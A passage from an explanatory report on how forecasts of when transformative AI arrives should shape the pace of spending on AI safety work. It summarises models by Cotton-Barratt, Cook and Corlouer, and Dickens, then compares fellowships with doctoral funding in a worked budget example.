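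This calculation leaves out growth. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the total when AI arrives, however late that is. The formula therefore uses past effort instead of future effort. The researchers' median guess was that three times as much effort had gone into preparing for later arrival as for early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work for later arrival worth about one and a half times as much as work for early arrival.

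Each median comes from only five to eight guesses, which varied widely. In the model without growth, the lowest guesses together give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest give about 150. But the probabilities have clearly changed since 2015. If the other medians still hold, preparing for early arrival is the better investment in both models as long as AI has at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, given that it arrives by 2085. The Metaculus median forecast of October 2032 implies a chance of more than 50%.

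### How Cook and Corlouer turn money into safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides how much to spend each year. The model works in five steps:

- Unspent money grows, by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%, through investment returns and new donors.
- The funder buys research, which includes knowledge and skilled researchers, and influence over the companies that build AI. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23% more new research, or 15% more new influence.
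- Both decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half in 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it.
- Research and influence combine into "preparedness". As preparedness rises, the chance that AGI goes well increases slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.
- A warning may come shortly before AGI, which lets the funder spend some of the remaining money at the last minute.

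With their best guesses, the central equations are:

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

yearly change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × c − 0.25 × influence

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (preparedness − threshold)))

Here c falls as competition for influence grows, and l sets how steep the middle of the curve is. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across all arrival dates, after subtracting 2% a year for other catastrophes.

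The table shows the best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. Cook and Corlouer give inconsistent figures for two cases, so those appear as ranges.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
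| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

According to one analysis, funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. If AI safety is moderately difficult, the best plan beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% with a median AI timeline of 2030, but by only 12% with a median of 2050.

Timelines have the largest effect in the table, but the funder should also spend faster if other catastrophes are more likely, if large grants lose less of their effectiveness, or if it starts with more money. A poorer funder does better by saving until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. That is probably also why the funder should spend slowest in the hard case when AGI is far away.

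The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, though he ran few simulations. The model also leaves out safety research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. A real funder controls only part of the money, so it must consider whether others will spend less when it spends more.

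The model's treatment of warnings is its least reliable part. In one test, a six-month warning that let the funder spend 10% of its money improved the outcome by 36%. But the equations make late spending less effective by giving it a smaller exponent, which lowers the result only when spending is above one unit. The estimated value of a warning therefore depends on whether the user enters spending in millions or billions of dollars. The main results avoid this problem because they assume no warning.

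### Can the model be updated for 2026?

The shortest timeline in the table had a median eight years away. Measured from late 2026, the Metaculus median is six years away, shorter than any case in Cook and Corlouer's main results. Their notebook accepts any two points on a timeline, such as the dates by which AGI is 50% and 75% likely, so a user can enter a new forecast if the 2022 code still runs.

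Updating the model would require new dates and new estimates of the starting money, past spending, the cost of influence and the current chance of success. The model started with $4 billion for AI safety, based on $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that $32.3 billion, and his company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. Halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

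A much simpler version is possible by hand. Suppose the yearly chance of TAI is constant at k, money grows at a rate r, and every unit of research improves the chance of success equally. Keeping the 2% for other catastrophes and the exponent of 0.3 for research, the best share of capital to spend each year is:

share = (k + 0.02 − 0.3r) / 0.7

If this is negative, the funder should keep saving.

| Median time to TAI | Money grows 8.5% a year | Money grows 20% a year |
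|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32% | 27% |
| 6 years (Metaculus) | 16% | 11% |
| 12 years (Ord) | 7% | 3% |
| 24 years (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3% | Nothing |

For a median eight years away, the formula gives 12% a year, less than half the full model's figure. This is probably partly because the formula leaves out influence, which gets more expensive over time and so is better bought early. Even so, it supports spending well above 5% a year for anyone who roughly agrees with Metaculus.

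### How much is a better forecast worth?

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. It compares a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to its summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one gains 40%, and one who makes the opposite correction gains 20%. Both figures depend on Cook's best guesses for the other inputs.

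Cook's detailed results suggest that the summary has these two the wrong way round. If the short timeline is right, switching from the medium-timeline plan to the right one raises the discounted chance of success from 17.8% to 21.3%, a relative gain of 20%. If the medium timeline is right, switching from the short-timeline plan raises it from 12.7% to 17.2%, a relative gain of 35%. A funder who wrongly expects AGI soon spends money that could have grown. Cook also writes that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from better forecasts.

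Small changes of opinion matter much less. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline, for example, has almost no effect on the result. So a funder that already takes both timelines seriously doesn't need to revise its plans after every new forecast, though a shift as large as the one in November 2026 may justify a revision.

### When should a field only build capacity?

Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model with lower spending rates. Once a decade, a group of donors decides how much of its money to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If enough research has been done by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors can use whatever money is left. If not, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance when AGI will come or how much research is enough.

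With a median AGI date of 2050, the donors should spend at most 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. These rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's, partly because money keeps its value after AGI in this model. In an earlier draft, money left over after AGI was worth nothing, and the donors sometimes did best by spending everything at once.

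When a reader asked what would happen if people were the scarce resource instead of money, Dickens gave an example in which the field has 1% of the workforce it needs, capacity-building returns 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. In that example, everyone should build capacity until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour should go to research. The answer was similar when he allowed for researchers who keep working for decades, but he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

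The 20% return and the 1% starting point explain most of this result. A workforce growing by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become 100 times larger, and research done before then would mostly fall short of what is needed. If the field already had 10% of the people it needed, it would reach full size in less than 13 years. The example also assumes that recruits become useful immediately and that recruitment never gets harder, which is why it resembles the earlier plan in which everyone recruits first and does research later.

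Cook and Corlouer's alternative model also treats people, skills and trust as a stock that grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Each year the field can use some of this stock for direct work, which helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the field should use 5–10% a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use no more than about 3% a year early on. But in the model, AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that allowing for very early arrival would mean more direct work at the start, so the model is a poor guide for anyone who accepts the November forecasts.

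### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away roughly $150 million in 2025, which is nearly 4% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed was available for all AI safety work in 2022. The true percentage could be higher or lower, because the amount of money available has changed since then and the team also funds some work on other catastrophic risks.

Most of the team's largest grantees run quick programmes or help people choose careers. They include MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which teaches short courses. The team's recent suggestions for new projects are also mostly quick, such as student retreats, workshops for policymakers and programmes for mid-career professionals.

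Coefficient Giving's calls leave room for slower work. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) invited the university's science faculty to apply for capacity-building money, so established academics could propose projects too. The grants website Granted AI lists separate career funding for graduate study, professional training and self-study. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to publish how much it spends on each.

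The slow commitments whose amounts are public are much smaller. They include about $2.4 million a year for CHAI and an initial $10 million for the planned institute for mathematicians. This count is far from complete, and universities and governments pay for most doctorates, but it suggests that safety funders already favour quick programmes.

Staff time may limit funders more than money does. The capacity-building team has 11 staff, so each handled about $14 million on average in 2025. When Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, the foundation shifted staff time to searching for gaps itself, even though it expected its governance funding to grow. If grantmakers are scarce, one large grant to an established organisation is easier to make than many small ones, whether the work pays off quickly or slowly.

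### One budget and three arrival dates

Suppose a funder has $100 million for training. Spending it all on fellowships would add 200 researchers after a year and a half. Spending it all on doctorates would add 200 graduates after six years, each 1.5 times as productive as a former fellow. Returns diminish within each programme, so a quarter of the money adds half as many people.

These figures are invented, but $500,000 per extra researcher is plausible. If the capacity-building team's $150 million had caused all of the field's growth of roughly 440 people a year, each person would have cost about $340,000. Many would have joined anyway, so the real cost per extra researcher is probably higher.

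The table shows the extra years of research completed before TAI, counted in years of a former fellow's work.

| Share spent on fellowships | TAI after 3 years | TAI after 8 years | TAI after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1,300 | 3,700 |
| 75% | 260 | 1,430 | 5,300 |
| 50% | 210 | 1,340 | 5,590 |
| 25% | 150 | 1,170 | 5,490 |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 4,200 |

If the three dates have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the funder gets the most research by spending 59% on fellowships. But this calculation counts every year of research equally, so the 20-year case dominates the total. Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work is worth less when the field has already done a lot, and this assumption shifts the best split towards fellowships. The shift is larger if the field keeps growing.

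| How the funder values extra research | Best share for fellowships if a graduate equals 1.5 fellows | Best share if a graduate equals 3 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 59% | 26% |
| Extra work matters less as the total rises, and the field stays at 1,100 people | 77% | 45% |
| The same, but the field grows 20% a year | 93% | 76% |

A doctoral graduate might contribute as much as three fellows by supervising juniors whom nobody else has time to mentor. So the funder needs to know how many graduates become good mentors at least as much as it needs a better forecast of TAI.

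Small errors in the forecast also matter little here. If the chance of TAI after three years rises from 40% to 50%, and the chance of TAI after 20 years falls from 25% to 15%, the best share for fellowships in the first case rises from 59% to 66%. A funder who kept the old split would lose less than 1% of the expected research. But if TAI took 20 years, a funder who had put everything into fellowships would get a third less research than the best split would have produced.

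Ord also recommends a balanced portfolio, although he told Wiblin that work aimed at AI arriving early has special advantages. Forethought sees greater leverage for some funders at later dates, which is another reason not to rely entirely on quick programmes.

The funder can also commit the doctoral budget in stages, guaranteeing support for students who have already started and deciding the size of each new intake a year at a time. If TAI then looks closer, the funder can move the money for future intakes to fellowships and still support current students until they finish.
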